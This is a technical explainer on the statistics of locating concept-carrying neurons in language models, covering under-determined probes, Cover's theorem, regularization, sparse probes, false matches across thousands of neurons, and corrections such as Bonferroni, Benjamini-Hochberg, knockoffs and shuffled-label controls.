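| Artifact of measurement | The mixture disappears when the data are sorted differently | Separate the poles, group passages by activation strength and include the words that follow |

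## What a few thousand examples leave undetermined in a layer of many thousand neurons

Researchers often look for the neurons in a layer that carry a property, such as whether a text is in French. A common method is to train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the property from the layer's activations, and check which neurons it relies on. The probing dataset may contain about 2,000 prompts, whereas one layer of Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 neurons. With so few examples the question is under-determined, meaning several incompatible answers would fit the data equally well even if no neuron were mixed.

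### More unknowns than equations

Put the activations in a matrix $X$ with one row for each of $n$ examples and one column for each of $d$ neurons. Let $y$ list the value the probe should produce for each example, such as 1 for French and 0 for other languages. A linear probe gives each neuron a weight and adds up the weighted activations, so a perfect fit requires weights $w$ with

$$Xw = y.$$

This is a system of $n$ equations with $d$ unknowns. Suppose that $w$ solves it, and that $v$ is a change to the weights that has no effect on any example, so that $Xv = 0$. Then $w + v$ is also a solution. The space of such changes has dimension $d$ minus the number of linearly independent rows of $X$. Since $X$ has only $n$ rows, this dimension is at least $d - n$. With 2,000 prompts and 14,336 neurons, the weights can change in at least 12,336 independent directions without affecting the fit.

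These changes can be large. If the activations follow no special pattern, any 2,000 neurons can fit every target exactly. Seven researchers could therefore each use a separate group of 2,000 neurons and publish lists of French neurons with no overlap.

Suppose, for example, that there are two prompts and three neurons. The activations are (1, 0, 1) on the first prompt and (0, 1, 1) on the second, and the target is 1 for both. The weights must satisfy $w_1 + w_3 = 1$ and $w_2 + w_3 = 1$, so every solution has the form $(1-t,\ 1-t,\ t)$ for some number $t$. The table gives three of these solutions.

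| Weights | Neurons that seem important | Prediction for a new input (1, 0, 0) | Sum of squared weights | Sum of absolute weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0) | 1 and 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (1/3, 1/3, 2/3) | All, mainly 3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 4/3 |

The prediction for (1, 0, 0) is $1-t$, which can be any number. The weights (−1, −1, 2) also fit, so we can't tell whether neuron 1 is evidence for or against the property.

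Every solution predicts 2 for the input (1, 1, 2), because that input is the sum of the two inputs already collected. Adding it to the dataset would not help. Adding (1, 0, 0) with its true target would determine $t$ and therefore all three weights. A new example narrows down the weights only if its activations are not a linear combination of the old ones.

### Cover's theorem

A probe usually only has to put each example on the right side of a boundary, so that $Xw$ is positive for French texts and negative for the others. This is easier than hitting exact targets. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, worked out how often it is possible when the labels are arbitrary.

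Take $n$ points in $d$ dimensions that are in general position, meaning that any $d$ or fewer of them are linearly independent. There are $2^n$ ways to give each point one of two labels. Let $C(n,d)$ be the number of these labelings that a flat boundary through the origin can separate. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives this number by adding one point at a time. Each separable labeling of the old points allows at least one label for the new point. It allows both labels if some separating boundary passes exactly through the new point, since one can then tilt the boundary slightly either way. Forcing the boundary through a point uses up one dimension, so there are $C(n,d-1)$ such cases:

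$$C(n+1,d) = C(n,d) + C(n,d-1), \qquad C(n,d) = 2\sum_{i=0}^{d-1}\binom{n-1}{i}.$$

Dividing this count by $2^n$ gives the fraction of labelings a linear probe can fit, which equals the probability of getting fewer than $d$ heads in $n-1$ tosses of a fair coin. If $n$ is at most $d$, $n-1$ tosses cannot produce $d$ heads, so the probability is 1 and a probe can fit any labels. If $n = 2d$, there are $2d-1$ tosses, and fewer than $d$ heads is as likely as $d$ or more, so a probe can fit half of all labelings.

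In a large layer, the share of labelings a probe can fit drops abruptly around $2d$ examples. For 14,336 neurons, $2d$ is 28,672. A probe could fit more than 99.99 percent of labelings of 28,000 examples, but only about 0.01 percent of labelings of 29,300. A study with 2,000 prompts is far below this threshold. Its probe would fit the training data perfectly even with random labels, so the perfect fit is no evidence that the layer represents the property.

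Cover also asked when the training examples settle the label of a new one. A new example is ambiguous if some boundaries that fit the training data put it on one side and others put it on the other. For random labels that a boundary can separate, and for large $d$, Cover's formula implies that nearly every new example is ambiguous until $n$ reaches $2d$. Beyond that, the ambiguous share is about

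$$\frac{1}{n/d - 1}.$$

With 14,336 neurons, about half of new examples would still be ambiguous after 43,000 training examples, and one in ten after 158,000. These figures are for random labels. In real data, examples of one category tend to lie close together, and training methods often put the boundary midway between the categories. Cover left out both effects, which make a probe more reliable on new examples than his formula would predict.

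Real activations are also correlated, so they vary in fewer directions than there are neurons. This makes arbitrary labels harder for a probe to fit but leaves its weights even less determined. If the 14,336 activations varied in only 1,000 directions, a probe could fit just half of all labelings of 2,000 prompts, but its weights could change in 13,336 directions without affecting its output. Gate values recorded before the nonlinearity always have a similar problem, because the block computes all 14,336 of them from a vector of 4,096 numbers. At least 10,240 directions stay free however many texts one collects.

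### Counting tokens instead of prompts

A prompt of 100 tokens gives 100 rows of activations. Two thousand such prompts give 200,000 rows, many more than the layer has neurons, so the equations may now have a single best solution. However, tokens from one prompt share a topic, a language and an author, so they repeat much of the same information. When one estimates an average from $N$ tokens in prompts of $m$ tokens each, and two tokens from the same prompt have a correlation of $\rho$, the data are worth about

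$$\frac{N}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent tokens. For 200,000 tokens in prompts of 100, this is about 18,300 if the correlation is 0.1, and about 6,500 if it is 0.3.

The weights can also be determined in theory but not in practice. Suppose that two neurons have activations of (1, 1) on one token and (1, 1.01) on another. If the targets are 1 and 1, the only solution is weights of (1, 0). If the second target is 1.01 instead, the only solution is (0, 1). A one percent change in one target moves all the weight from the first neuron to the second. Neurons with similar functions are common enough for this to matter, and hundreds of tokens from the same text will not separate them.

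Many labels also apply to a whole prompt. If a prompt is in French, so are nearly all of its tokens, so 200,000 tokens from 2,000 prompts provide only 2,000 separate labels. A probe may identify each prompt by its topic and memorize its label. One can check for this by assigning random labels to whole prompts and seeing whether the probe can still fit them. Test tokens should also come from prompts not used in training, since otherwise the probe can score well by recognizing the prompt.

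Some studies average activations over tokens, which leaves fewer rows of data. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) looked for neurons that respond to particular programming languages. Their dataset had about 2.76 million tokens from 5,397 source files, but they averaged each neuron's activations over a file, which left at most 5,397 rows. The largest model they studied has 16,384 neurons per layer. For a probe that could use all of them, the data would have left at least 10,987 directions undetermined, but their probes could use only a few neurons at a time.

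### How regularization chooses an answer

Most software for training probes returns a single set of weights even when many sets fit, because it uses regularization, which adds a penalty for large weights. Ridge regression penalizes the sum of squared weights. In the example with three neurons, a very small ridge penalty leads to (1/3, 1/3, 2/3), the solution with the smallest sum of squares, which gives weight to all three neurons. The lasso penalizes the sum of absolute weights and leads to (0, 0, 1), which gives weight only to neuron 3. Both probes fit the same data equally well, so their weights differ only because of the penalty.

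Which neurons the lasso picks can depend on the scale of their activations. Suppose neuron 3's activations were 0.4 times as large, so that the two prompts give (1, 0, 0.4) and (0, 1, 0.4). Using neuron 3 alone now requires a weight of 2.5, which the lasso penalizes more than the total of 2 for the weights (1, 1, 0), so it switches to neurons 1 and 2. In a gated model, multiplying the neuron's linear input weights by 0.4 and its output vector by 2.5 makes this change without affecting the model's behavior. Rescaling every neuron to the same spread before fitting avoids this problem, but the spread depends on which texts are in the dataset.

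A penalty is in effect an assumption about how the property is stored. Ridge regression suits a property that many neurons each contribute to a little, and the lasso suits one that depends on a few neurons. Researchers can compare these assumptions by checking which probe predicts better on new texts. The comparison may be evidence about whether the information is concentrated or spread out, but it can't tell apart the contributions of neurons that rise and fall together in all the texts.

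*Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) used a probe with an elastic net, which combines L1 and L2 penalties so that the probe can use both single neurons and groups of neurons. It found that information about verbs was spread over many neurons, while information about interjections was concentrated in fewer. This difference is more informative than either count, because changing the mix of penalties would change how many neurons the probe selects for each word class.

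### Good predictions from the wrong neurons

Researchers usually test a probe on examples held out from training. Good accuracy on these examples rules out pure memorization and shows that the layer's activations contain information about the property, at least for similar texts, but it doesn't show that the probe has found the right neurons. In the example above, suppose that neuron 3's activation equals the sum of the other two on every text of the kind collected. All solutions then make identical predictions on held-out texts of this kind, so a probe that relies on neurons 1 and 2 gets the same score as one that relies on neuron 3.

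Many studies rank neurons by their importance to a probe, then test the ranking by training the same kind of probe on only the top few. *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021) showed that this test confuses the quality of the ranking with the quality of the probe. The "neurons" in that paper were the 768 numbers that represent a word in multilingual BERT, an older language model, rather than MLP neurons, but the test has the same problem for both.

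Antverg and Belinkov used two probes. One was an ordinary linear classifier, which ranks neurons by the size of their weights. The other modeled each neuron's values as a bell curve and ranked neurons by repeatedly adding the one that most improved its predictions. A third ranking, made without a probe, ordered neurons by how much their average activation differed between the labels. They gave each probe all three rankings, the same rankings in reverse, and a random one, and repeated this for 156 combinations of language, grammatical property and layer.

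If probe accuracy measured the quality of a ranking, a probe with a good ranking would beat one with a random or reversed ranking. This held in almost half of the 156 cases. In the rest, one of the probes did better with a random or reversed ranking than the other did with its best ranking. The bell-curve probe often scored higher because it was better at memorizing which label goes with which word. Antverg and Belinkov found this by assigning random labels to words, which a probe can predict only by memorizing them. In other cases the same probe failed because the neurons' values didn't follow bell curves.

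The rankings held some information, since a given probe usually did better with a ranking than with its reverse, and the three methods' lists of the top 100 neurons overlapped more than chance would produce. But a ranking that helps a probe may miss the neurons the model uses. Antverg and Belinkov tested this by shifting the values of top-ranked neurons toward those typical of another label. For Spanish gender in layer 2, shifting 50 neurons from the ranking by average differences changed only the gender of the predicted word in 37 percent of predictions. The bell-curve ranking reached only 25 percent, with 80 neurons, even though the ranking by average differences had usually done worse than the other two in the tests with probes.

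A better way to test a ranking is therefore to train several kinds of probe on the same list of neurons and compare the results with those from random lists of the same length. This separates the effect of the list from the effect of the probe, but finding out whether the model uses the neurons requires intervening on them.

### When only a few neurons matter

A few thousand examples can be enough if the property depends on only a few neurons. Suppose $k$ neurons have nonzero weights and any $2k$ columns of $X$ are linearly independent. Two different solutions with $k$ neurons each would differ by a nonzero $v$ that involves at most $2k$ neurons and satisfies $Xv = 0$. Linear independence rules out such a $v$, so there is only one solution with $k$ neurons. In the three-neuron example, any two columns are independent, so (0, 0, 1) is the only solution that uses one neuron. If the property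 might depend on two neurons, (1, 1, 0) fits the two prompts equally well.

This argument assumes exact targets and a search through every possible set of neurons. Compressed sensing, a branch of mathematics about recovering signals from few measurements, provides practical methods that also tolerate some noise. They need roughly

$$k\,\log(d/k)$$

examples, times a constant, because that is about how much information it takes to say which $k$ of $d$ neurons matter. For 14,336 neurons, the formula gives about 73 examples if 10 neurons matter, 500 if 100 do and 2,700 if 1,000 do. The constant can be several times larger than 1, so 2,000 prompts may be plenty for 10 neurons but are too few for 1,000.

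The guarantee also requires that the neurons' activations not be too strongly correlated. If two neurons have nearly the same activations throughout the dataset, a sparse method will tend to pick one and drop the other, and a slightly different sample may reverse the choice. The formula can't show whether the property depends on only a few neurons, so one has to establish this separately, for instance by checking how accuracy on held-out texts improves as the probe is allowed to use more neurons.

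Gurnee and colleagues did this in 2023 with sparse probes, which can use at most $k$ neurons. They tested more than 100 properties in seven Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Picking the best $k$ neurons is a very hard search problem in general, but for small $k$ they used an algorithm that finds the provably best set for the dataset. This avoids confusing a bad ranking of the neurons with a bad probe.

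A limit on $k$ also makes a good fit more meaningful. A single neuron with a threshold can split 2,000 examples into two classes in at most 4,000 ways, so all 14,336 neurons together can produce at most about 57 million of the $2^{2000}$ possible labelings. If one neuron separates 2,000 examples perfectly, luck is therefore not a plausible explanation. Luck could explain a perfect split of only about 20 examples when there are thousands of neurons to search.

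The probes found many neurons that seemed to detect a single compound word, such as "social security". For each of 21 compounds, some texts in the dataset ended with the whole compound and others had only one of its two words in that position. Many individual neurons separated the two kinds of text almost perfectly. When Gurnee and colleagues tested the same neurons on much more text, the neurons fired on a wide range of unrelated phrases. The original dataset contained none of these phrases, so held-out examples from it would not have revealed these responses. The sum of three neurons' activations still separated "social security" almost perfectly from everything else the researchers observed.

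Sparse probes also don't show why a property needs several neurons. If one neuron predicts poorly whether a text is about a living female soccer player, but three predict it well, this could be superposition, with three mixed neurons that together single out the property. The three could also be clean neurons for being alive, being female and playing soccer. This second possibility is realistic, because Gurnee and colleagues found neurons for a person's gender and for whether the person is alive. They also warn that a search for the smallest set can leave out important neurons that duplicate others in the dataset, and suggest removing the neurons already found and searching again.

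The assumption of sparsity, which makes small samples sufficient, did not hold for every property. A probe for telling true from false factual statements kept improving until it used about 1,024 neurons, when its accuracy reached 90 percent in the best layer. Gurnee and colleagues suspected that the probe was detecting how unexpected a statement was rather than whether it was false.

### How much data a probe needs

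In *On the data requirements of probing*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) asked how many examples it takes to compare two probes reliably, for instance to show that a property is easier to read from one model than from another. Common datasets at the time ranged from hundreds of examples to more than 100,000, and there was no agreed way to choose a size.

Their method starts with a small pilot study that measures the difference in accuracy between the probes. It then uses a standard result from learning theory. If a probe comes from a set of $|F|$ possible classifiers, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ its accuracy falls short of the best possible by no more than

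$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2|F|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Setting $\varepsilon$ to half the difference from the pilot study and solving for $n$ gives the recommended number of training examples. A difference half as large requires four times as many examples.

Zhu and colleagues calculate that a probe on 4,096 numbers needs about 40,000 examples for an $\varepsilon$ of 0.05, but they miscount the possible classifiers. The probe has 4,097 weights, each of which can take $2^{32}$ values, and they multiply these two numbers instead of raising $2^{32}$ to the power 4,097. The correct count brings the requirement to about 73 million examples. A guarantee this general requires too many examples to be useful, because it must hold even for the worst possible data.

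Their simulations don't depend on the formula and are a better guide. They repeatedly drew test samples and counted how often a statistical test found a difference between the two probes, with a target of at least 80 percent. They found that 1,024 training and 256 test examples were enough to distinguish BERT from a version damaged by training on scrambled text. Comparing BERT with GloVe, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector, took 16,384 training and 4,096 test examples because the accuracies differed by only a few percentage points. A third comparison, between a linear probe and a small neural network on the same BERT representations, still did not reveal a reliable difference with about 65,000 training examples.

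These numbers are for whole representations, most of them much smaller than an MLP layer. They show how much data is needed to establish that a property is easier to read from one representation than another. Identifying the neurons responsible is harder, and a dataset large enough for the comparison can still be too small to determine which neurons they are.

### What exact activations settle

One reply to this is that neural networks are unusually easy to measure. Recordings from a brain are noisy, but a researcher can read a model's activations to the precision of the computer's arithmetic, and can run the same text again with one word changed. Gurnee and colleagues give this as a reason to think researchers could eventually understand networks completely.

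An exact measurement shows what a neuron did on a given text, however many other neurons the layer has. A single text can also refute a general claim about the neuron. If it fires strongly on a German sentence, it doesn't fire only on French, whatever the other 14,335 neurons are doing. The rank argument therefore doesn't apply to the question of what makes one neuron fire, and describing one neuron doesn't require more examples than the layer has neurons. The number required depends on how varied and how rare the neuron's firings are.

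But exact measurement gives the entries of $X$, and the rank argument is about the weights $w$. In the three-neuron example, every activation was exact and the weights were still undetermined. An exact record also doesn't cover texts that nobody ran through the model. Partly for this reason, Gurnee and colleagues consider it extremely difficult to prove that their French neuron, which also fired on French names in texts in other languages, has only one meaning.

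### What the weights settle

Anyone can download an open model's weights, so some questions about its neurons can be answered without estimating anything. For example, a neuron's activation, its output vector and the unembedding together give its direct contribution to the score for the token "John", exact except for the final rescaling step. A single text is enough to calculate this for every neuron. This doesn't require fitting a probe, so having fewer examples than neurons doesn't matter.

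The input weights are just as informative about how the neuron responds to a residual stream vector. Because the block rescales the vector before it reaches the neuron, the weights also limit how strongly the neuron can fire.

Questions that involve something outside the model can't be answered from its weights alone. No weight connects a model's neurons to the label "French", because people supplied the label. Connecting the two requires labeled texts, and the rank argument applies again. The input weights also don't show which texts make a neuron fire, because every earlier layer helps turn a text into the vector the neuron receives. A neuron's indirect effects are hard to read from the weights too, because later layers respond to its output differently in different contexts.

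### Reading neurons in the vocabulary

One way to get some meaning from weights alone is to compare them with the model's vocabulary. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, take a neuron's weight vector $w$ and multiply it by the unembedding $U$, which gives one score per token. A vector with a single clear meaning should have large scores for a few related tokens and small ones for the rest. Kurtosis measures how far a set of scores $z$ has this shape:

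$$\mathrm{Kurt}(z) = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^4\right] - 3,$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores. It is zero for a bell curve and high when a few scores are extreme. Avrahamy and colleagues checked this on neurons that earlier research had linked to single concepts. The median such neuron in Llama-2-7B had a higher kurtosis than 90 percent of random neurons from the same layers.

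Their method, ROTATE, splits a mixed weight vector into parts called vocabulary channels. It searches for a vector $v$ that has the same length as $w$ and minimizes

$$-\lambda\,\log\bigl(1+\mathrm{Kurt}(vU)\bigr) + 1 - \cos(v,w),$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much kurtosis matters compared with staying close to $w$. After finding one channel, the method hides the tokens with the most extreme scores and searches again, up to 50 times per weight vector. None of this requires running the model on any text.

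In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, neuron 9005 of layer 18 has gate channels for "negative" and for "until". The neuron activates positively on technical text about negation and polarity, and negatively on phrases such as "it wasn't until 1817". The channels from its gate and linear input weights together account for both the positive and negative activations.

To test the method, Avrahamy and colleagues took 100 random neurons from each of two layers in Gemma-2-2B and in Llama-3.1-8B. They had a language model describe each channel from its top tokens and the passages that activated it most strongly in a set of 2 million tokens, so naming the channels did require data. In one test, new texts written to match a channel's description activated the neuron significantly more than texts written not to match it for 46 to 71 percent of channels, depending on the layer. The same was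 true for 33 to 49 percent of sparse autoencoder features and 17 to 25 percent of random descriptions.

A further test measured how much of a neuron's behavior the channels cover. A language model had to match texts from among the 1,000 that activated a neuron most to the right channel's description, out of five options. It succeeded in 49 to 60 percent of cases. Avrahamy and colleagues conclude that the channels cover most of the strongest activations, but random guessing would succeed 20 percent of the time. If the model guessed whenever it didn't recognize the right description, it recognized the description in 36 to 50 percent of cases.

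A version of the original problem also arises here, because there are endlessly many ways to split a single vector into parts. ROTATE chooses among them by kurtosis, much as the lasso chooses among weights by their total size. When Avrahamy and colleagues ran it from four random starting points on 50 neurons, the matched channels had an average cosine similarity of 0.9. This shows that choosing by kurtosis gives fairly stable results, but not that the model processes the channels separately.

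They also removed channels from the weights. Removing the channel that best matched a text brought the neuron's activation on that text close to zero, while removing a different channel left it nearly unchanged. Part of this result follows from the method, because they had matched texts to channels by how well each text's vector lined up with the channel.

ROTATE can't find functions unrelated to particular tokens. Avrahamy and colleagues mention neurons that track a token's position and neurons that adjust the model's confidence. For neurons that do correspond to words, ROTATE can suggest meanings that don't appear in the passages that activate them most strongly. Its descriptions did especially well on moderately strong activations, where a language model chose them over those of a leading activation-based method in 63 to 69 percent of comparisons. A researcher with few texts could use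 ROTATE's channels as hypotheses and look for texts that test each one.

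## False matches when thousands of neurons are searched

Instead of training a probe, a researcher may search a layer for the neuron whose activation best matches a concept. The rank argument doesn't apply, because the search tests each neuron separately. But in a search of thousands of neurons, some will match the concept by chance.

Suppose a researcher has 2,000 texts, half of them in French, and calculates the correlation between each neuron's activation and whether the text is in French. The p-value of a correlation is the probability that a neuron unrelated to French would have a correlation at least as strong. Researchers in many fields call a result significant if its p-value is below 5 percent. If none of the 14,336 neurons in a layer of Llama-3.1-8B were related to French, about 717 would have p-values below that threshold. With more texts, there would be about as many false matches,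 but their correlations would be weaker.

### The strongest chance correlation

Over $n$ independent texts, an unrelated neuron's correlation with the label varies around zero, roughly as a bell curve with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n}$. The probability of landing more than $t$ standard deviations from zero falls approximately like $e^{-t^2/2}$. The strongest of $d$ chance matches should lie near the value that one neuron in $d$ exceeds, so $e^{-t^2/2} = 1/d$ and $t = \sqrt{2\ln d}$. As a correlation, this is

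$$r_{\max} \approx \sqrt{\frac{2\ln d}{n}}.$$

For 14,336 neurons, $2\ln d$ is about 19.1, so the highest correlation expected by chance is about 0.25 with 300 texts and 0.10 with 2,000. These estimates are slightly too high because the formula leaves out some smaller terms. A more exact calculation gives typical values of 0.23 and 0.09.

Fan, Shao and Zhou (2015) prove a more general result in *Are Discoveries Spurious?*. For $d$ uncorrelated variables and $n$ samples, $n$ times the square of the best chance correlation behaves like the largest of $d$ squared standard normal variables. For the best combination of $s$ variables, this quantity behaves like the sum of the $s$ largest. By this rule, with 2,000 texts, the best combination of ten unrelated neurons would reach a correlation of about 0.26.

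The number of false matches depends heavily on the threshold. With 2,000 texts, the expected number is 0.1 above a correlation of 0.10, 5 above 0.08 and 105 above 0.06. Hero and Rajaratnam (2015), in *Foundational principles for large scale inference*, describe the same kind of abrupt jump in searches for correlated pairs of variables. They also show that, with 10,000 variables and 100 samples, doubling the samples allows a million times as many variables at the same rate of false positives.

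Correlations between neurons in a real layer change these figures. If the layer consisted of groups of ten near-identical neurons, it would have about 1,434 distinct ones, and the highest correlation arising by chance with 2,000 texts would fall from 0.098 to 0.085. The number of false matches at the 5 percent threshold would still average 717, but it would vary more from study to study because near-identical neurons pass or fail together.

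The formula can fail badly for rare concepts. Suppose only two of the 2,000 texts mention a concept, and each neuron fires on a single random text. About 14 of the 14,336 neurons would fire on one of those two texts by chance, and each would have a correlation of 0.71 with the concept.

### The "number neurons"

A well-known dispute over such a search concerns units in an image network. The same statistics apply to MLP neurons in a language model because the test uses only a table of activations, whose rows can be either images or texts.

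Nasr, Viswanathan and Nieder (2019), in *Number detectors spontaneously emerge in a deep neural network*, trained a network to recognize objects in photographs and then showed it 336 images of dots. The images covered 16 numbers of dots, from 1 to 30, in three styles, with seven images for each combination. One style had dots of random size and spacing, another kept the total area and density constant, and the third used various shapes within a constant outline. The network's final layer had 37,632 units.

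A unit counted as number-selective if its response differed significantly between numbers (p < 0.01) and the test found no significant effect of style or interaction between number and style. This was true of 3,601 units, or 9.6 percent. Each responded most to one number, much like neurons recorded in monkeys. A small classifier that used only these units was 81 percent accurate at telling whether two new images had the same number of dots, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

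Zhang and Wu (2020), in *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks*, repeated the test with more images. With 20 images per combination, the share of number-selective units fell to about 2 percent, and with 80 it fell to zero. They also ran the original test on a network with random weights, where 12.8 percent of units passed, more than in the trained network. They concluded that the original finding came from testing too many units on too few images.

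Too few images were part of the problem, but false matches alone can't explain the result. At a 1 percent threshold, chance would produce at most about 376 units, roughly a tenth of those found, and adding images doesn't lower the rate of chance matches. A better explanation is that the test also required style to have no significant effect. A weak effect of style is easy to miss with seven images per combination, but with 80 the test detects even slight effects, which disqualify the unit. Many of the 3,601 units therefore probably responded to number, but also to the size, shape or spacing of the dots.

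Zhang and Wu also trained a network to count dots, and about 60 percent of its units still passed with 100 images per combination. This shows that units can pass the test even with a large sample. But when the dots varied 50 percent more in size than in training, the share that passed again fell to zero.

A study of language models can make the same mistake by calling a neuron "French, whatever the topic" because topic had no significant effect. With few texts, almost nothing has a significant effect. It is better to estimate the size of topic's effect, with a margin of error, and show that it is small.

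Other researchers consider the number-selective units in untrained networks a real effect. In *Number-selective units can spontaneously arise in untrained deep neural networks*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2020) randomly rearranged the weights of a trained image classifier, AlexNet, and still found such units. They concluded that number tuning can arise without learning. In *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense*, Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 7.7 percent of units in an untrained AlexNet and 5.7 percent in a trained one were number-selective, so this test can't show what training adds.

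Cho and colleagues did find a difference between the trained and untrained networks with a harder test. They trained a classifier on the whole layer to pick the image with the higher proportion of white dots, including cases where the other image had more white dots in total. In those cases, the classifier was right 49.9 percent of the time with the untrained network and 60.6 percent with the trained one. Training had changed how the units jointly represented number and proportion, which counting selective units did not reveal.

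### Sentiment in a network that has learned nothing

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found brain regions that seemed to respond. They did not correct for the number of regions they tested. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has similar problems.

Its simplest example uses BERT with random weights and 300 sentences from film reviews. The paper tests for correlations between sentiment and the principal components of each layer, which are the directions along which activations vary most. Some correlations have p-values below 5 percent, but according to the paper they would probably not survive a correction for multiple tests. A probe also predicts sentiment with some accuracy on held-out sentences. This need not be due to chance, because even a random network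 passes on information about which words it received, and words such as "awful" predict a negative review.

The paper distinguishes four ways in which an explanation can fail. The examples here apply them to a search for neurons.

| Failure | Example | Would more texts of the same kind help? | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | A neuron matches the concept in this sample by chance | Yes, but the search still needs a correction for the number of tests | Collect more data, correct for multiple tests and report the uncertainty |
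| Misspecification | No single neuron follows the concept closely, so even the best match is poor | No | Allow other explanations, such as groups of neurons |
| Non-identifiability | Two neurons fire together in every text, so either could be the answer | No | Narrow the range of explanations, or find texts or interventions that separate them |
| Claim mismatch | A neuron predicts sentiment, and the study claims that the model uses it to judge sentiment | No | Measure what the claim is about, and compare with a suitable control |

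More data can make the last three failures harder to notice, because it can give strong evidence for a correlation that doesn't support the study's conclusion. The paper describes non-identifiability as the deepest problem and illustrates it with a tiny network. Two units each copy the input, and the output is on if either unit is on. Removing one unit never changes the output, so "the first unit turns the output on" and "the second unit turns the output on" both fit, however many inputs are tested. Switching each unit on by hand while the input is off shows that both affect the output.

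### Correcting for the number of tests

The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. For 14,336 neurons, a 5 percent threshold becomes

$$\frac{0.05}{14{,}336} \approx 0.0000035.$$

To count as a match, a neuron then needs a correlation of about 0.26 if the search uses 300 texts, or about 0.10 if it uses 2,000. If no neuron is related to the concept, the probability of one or more false matches is at most 5 percent, even if the neurons are correlated with each other.

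The number of tests must include everything the researcher searched, even if they report only one layer or concept. Searching all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B covers 458,752 neurons and lowers the threshold to about 0.00000011. Testing each pole separately halves that threshold.

Bonferroni's correction is strict, and it will miss many neurons that are weakly but truly related to the concept. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure instead limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false matches among the neurons one accepts. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest $k$ for which

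$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k\,q}{d},$$

where $q$ is the chosen rate. The researcher accepts the first $k$ neurons. With $q = 0.05$, the limit for the 100th neuron is $100 \times 0.05/14{,}336 \approx 0.00035$, about a hundred times more lenient than Bonferroni's threshold. With 2,000 texts, this is a correlation of about 0.08. Chance alone produces about 5 matches above that level, so if 100 neurons lie above it, about 5 percent of them should be false. The guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of positive correlation, but not for every kind of dependence.

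In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) used a method designed for correlated variables to look for sparse autoencoder features related to sentiment in Pythia-70M. The data were 4,096 sentences from film reviews. Enkhbayar kept the 512 most active of 32,768 features and made an artificial copy of each, called a knockoff. The knockoffs have the same correlations as the real features but no connection of their own to the labels. Enkhbayar then gave both sets to a classifier and selected the features that got much larger weights than their knockoffs.

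If a feature is irrelevant, its knockoff is just as likely to win. The number of knockoffs that win by a given margin therefore estimates how many irrelevant features win by that margin. With a target false discovery rate of 10 percent, the method kept 129 features, which means at most 11 knockoffs won by the same margin.

A relevant feature can fail the test, so the result doesn't establish Enkhbayar's conclusion that the other 75 percent of features are noise or spurious correlations. The knockoffs also rely on treating the activations as normally distributed, which is a poor fit for features that are usually zero.

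These corrections only address matches that arise by chance. Suppose most of the French texts in a dataset are recipes and few of the other texts are. A neuron that responds to cooking will have a tiny p-value for French, and no such correction will remove this false match.

### Choosing on one half and testing on the other

A researcher can also divide the texts into two halves, use the first to choose candidate neurons, and test only those on the second. With 1,000 texts in each half, the best chance match in the first half has a correlation of about 0.14. In the second half, the same neuron's correlation should be near zero, give or take 0.03. With 20 candidates, the Bonferroni threshold for the second half is 0.05/20, or 0.0025, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.10.

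This test is no easier to pass than a corrected search through all 2,000 texts. Its main benefit is an unbiased estimate of how strong the match is. The winner of a search usually scores high partly by luck, so its correlation in the first half is too high on average. Its correlation in the second half doesn't have this bias, provided the researcher looks at that half only once.

The split rules out matches that depend on chance patterns in the first half. It doesn't work if passages from one document, or near-copies of it, end up in both halves. It also doesn't catch false matches caused by something both halves share, so the cooking neuron would pass again.

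### Shuffled labels, random directions and random networks

To see what a search finds when there is nothing to find, a researcher can shuffle the labels among the texts, repeat the whole search and record the best score. After $B$ shuffles, of which $b$ produced a score at least as high as the real one, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1+b}{B+1}.$$

The lowest possible p-value is 0.048 with 20 shuffles and 0.0099 with 100. Shuffling the labels leaves the activations unchanged, so this method accounts for correlated neurons and rare firings, unlike the formula for the highest correlation arising by chance. If tokens from one prompt share a label, labels must be shuffled between whole prompts so that those tokens still share one.

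Repeating the search with shuffled labels rules out luck, including luck from trying many layers or settings, as long as every repetition tries them too. But if much of the French text is recipes, shuffling the French labels also breaks their connection to recipes. A neuron that responds to cooking, not French, will then easily beat the shuffled results.

Comparing single neurons with random directions (arbitrary mixtures of neurons), as Gurnee and colleagues did, tests whether the single neurons do better. A fair comparison searches as many random directions as neurons, since otherwise the neurons have more chances to match by luck. If the best random direction does as well as the best neuron, the information may be spread across the layer, or both matches may be luck. Repeating the search with shuffled labels can help tell which.

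This control has a weakness when concepts are rare. A neuron that fires on only a few texts can match a rare concept by chance, while a mixture of thousands of neurons varies more smoothly and rarely does. The neuron may then match the concept better than the mixture only because it fires rarely.

Running the same analysis on a randomized network, which has the same architecture but random weights, shows how much of a result comes from the input and the architecture without any training. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* compares probes on BERT with probes on 100 randomized copies, using the p-value formula above. For sentiment, with 1,000 sentences, probes on every layer of the trained model did better than guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random networks. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were distinguishable from them.

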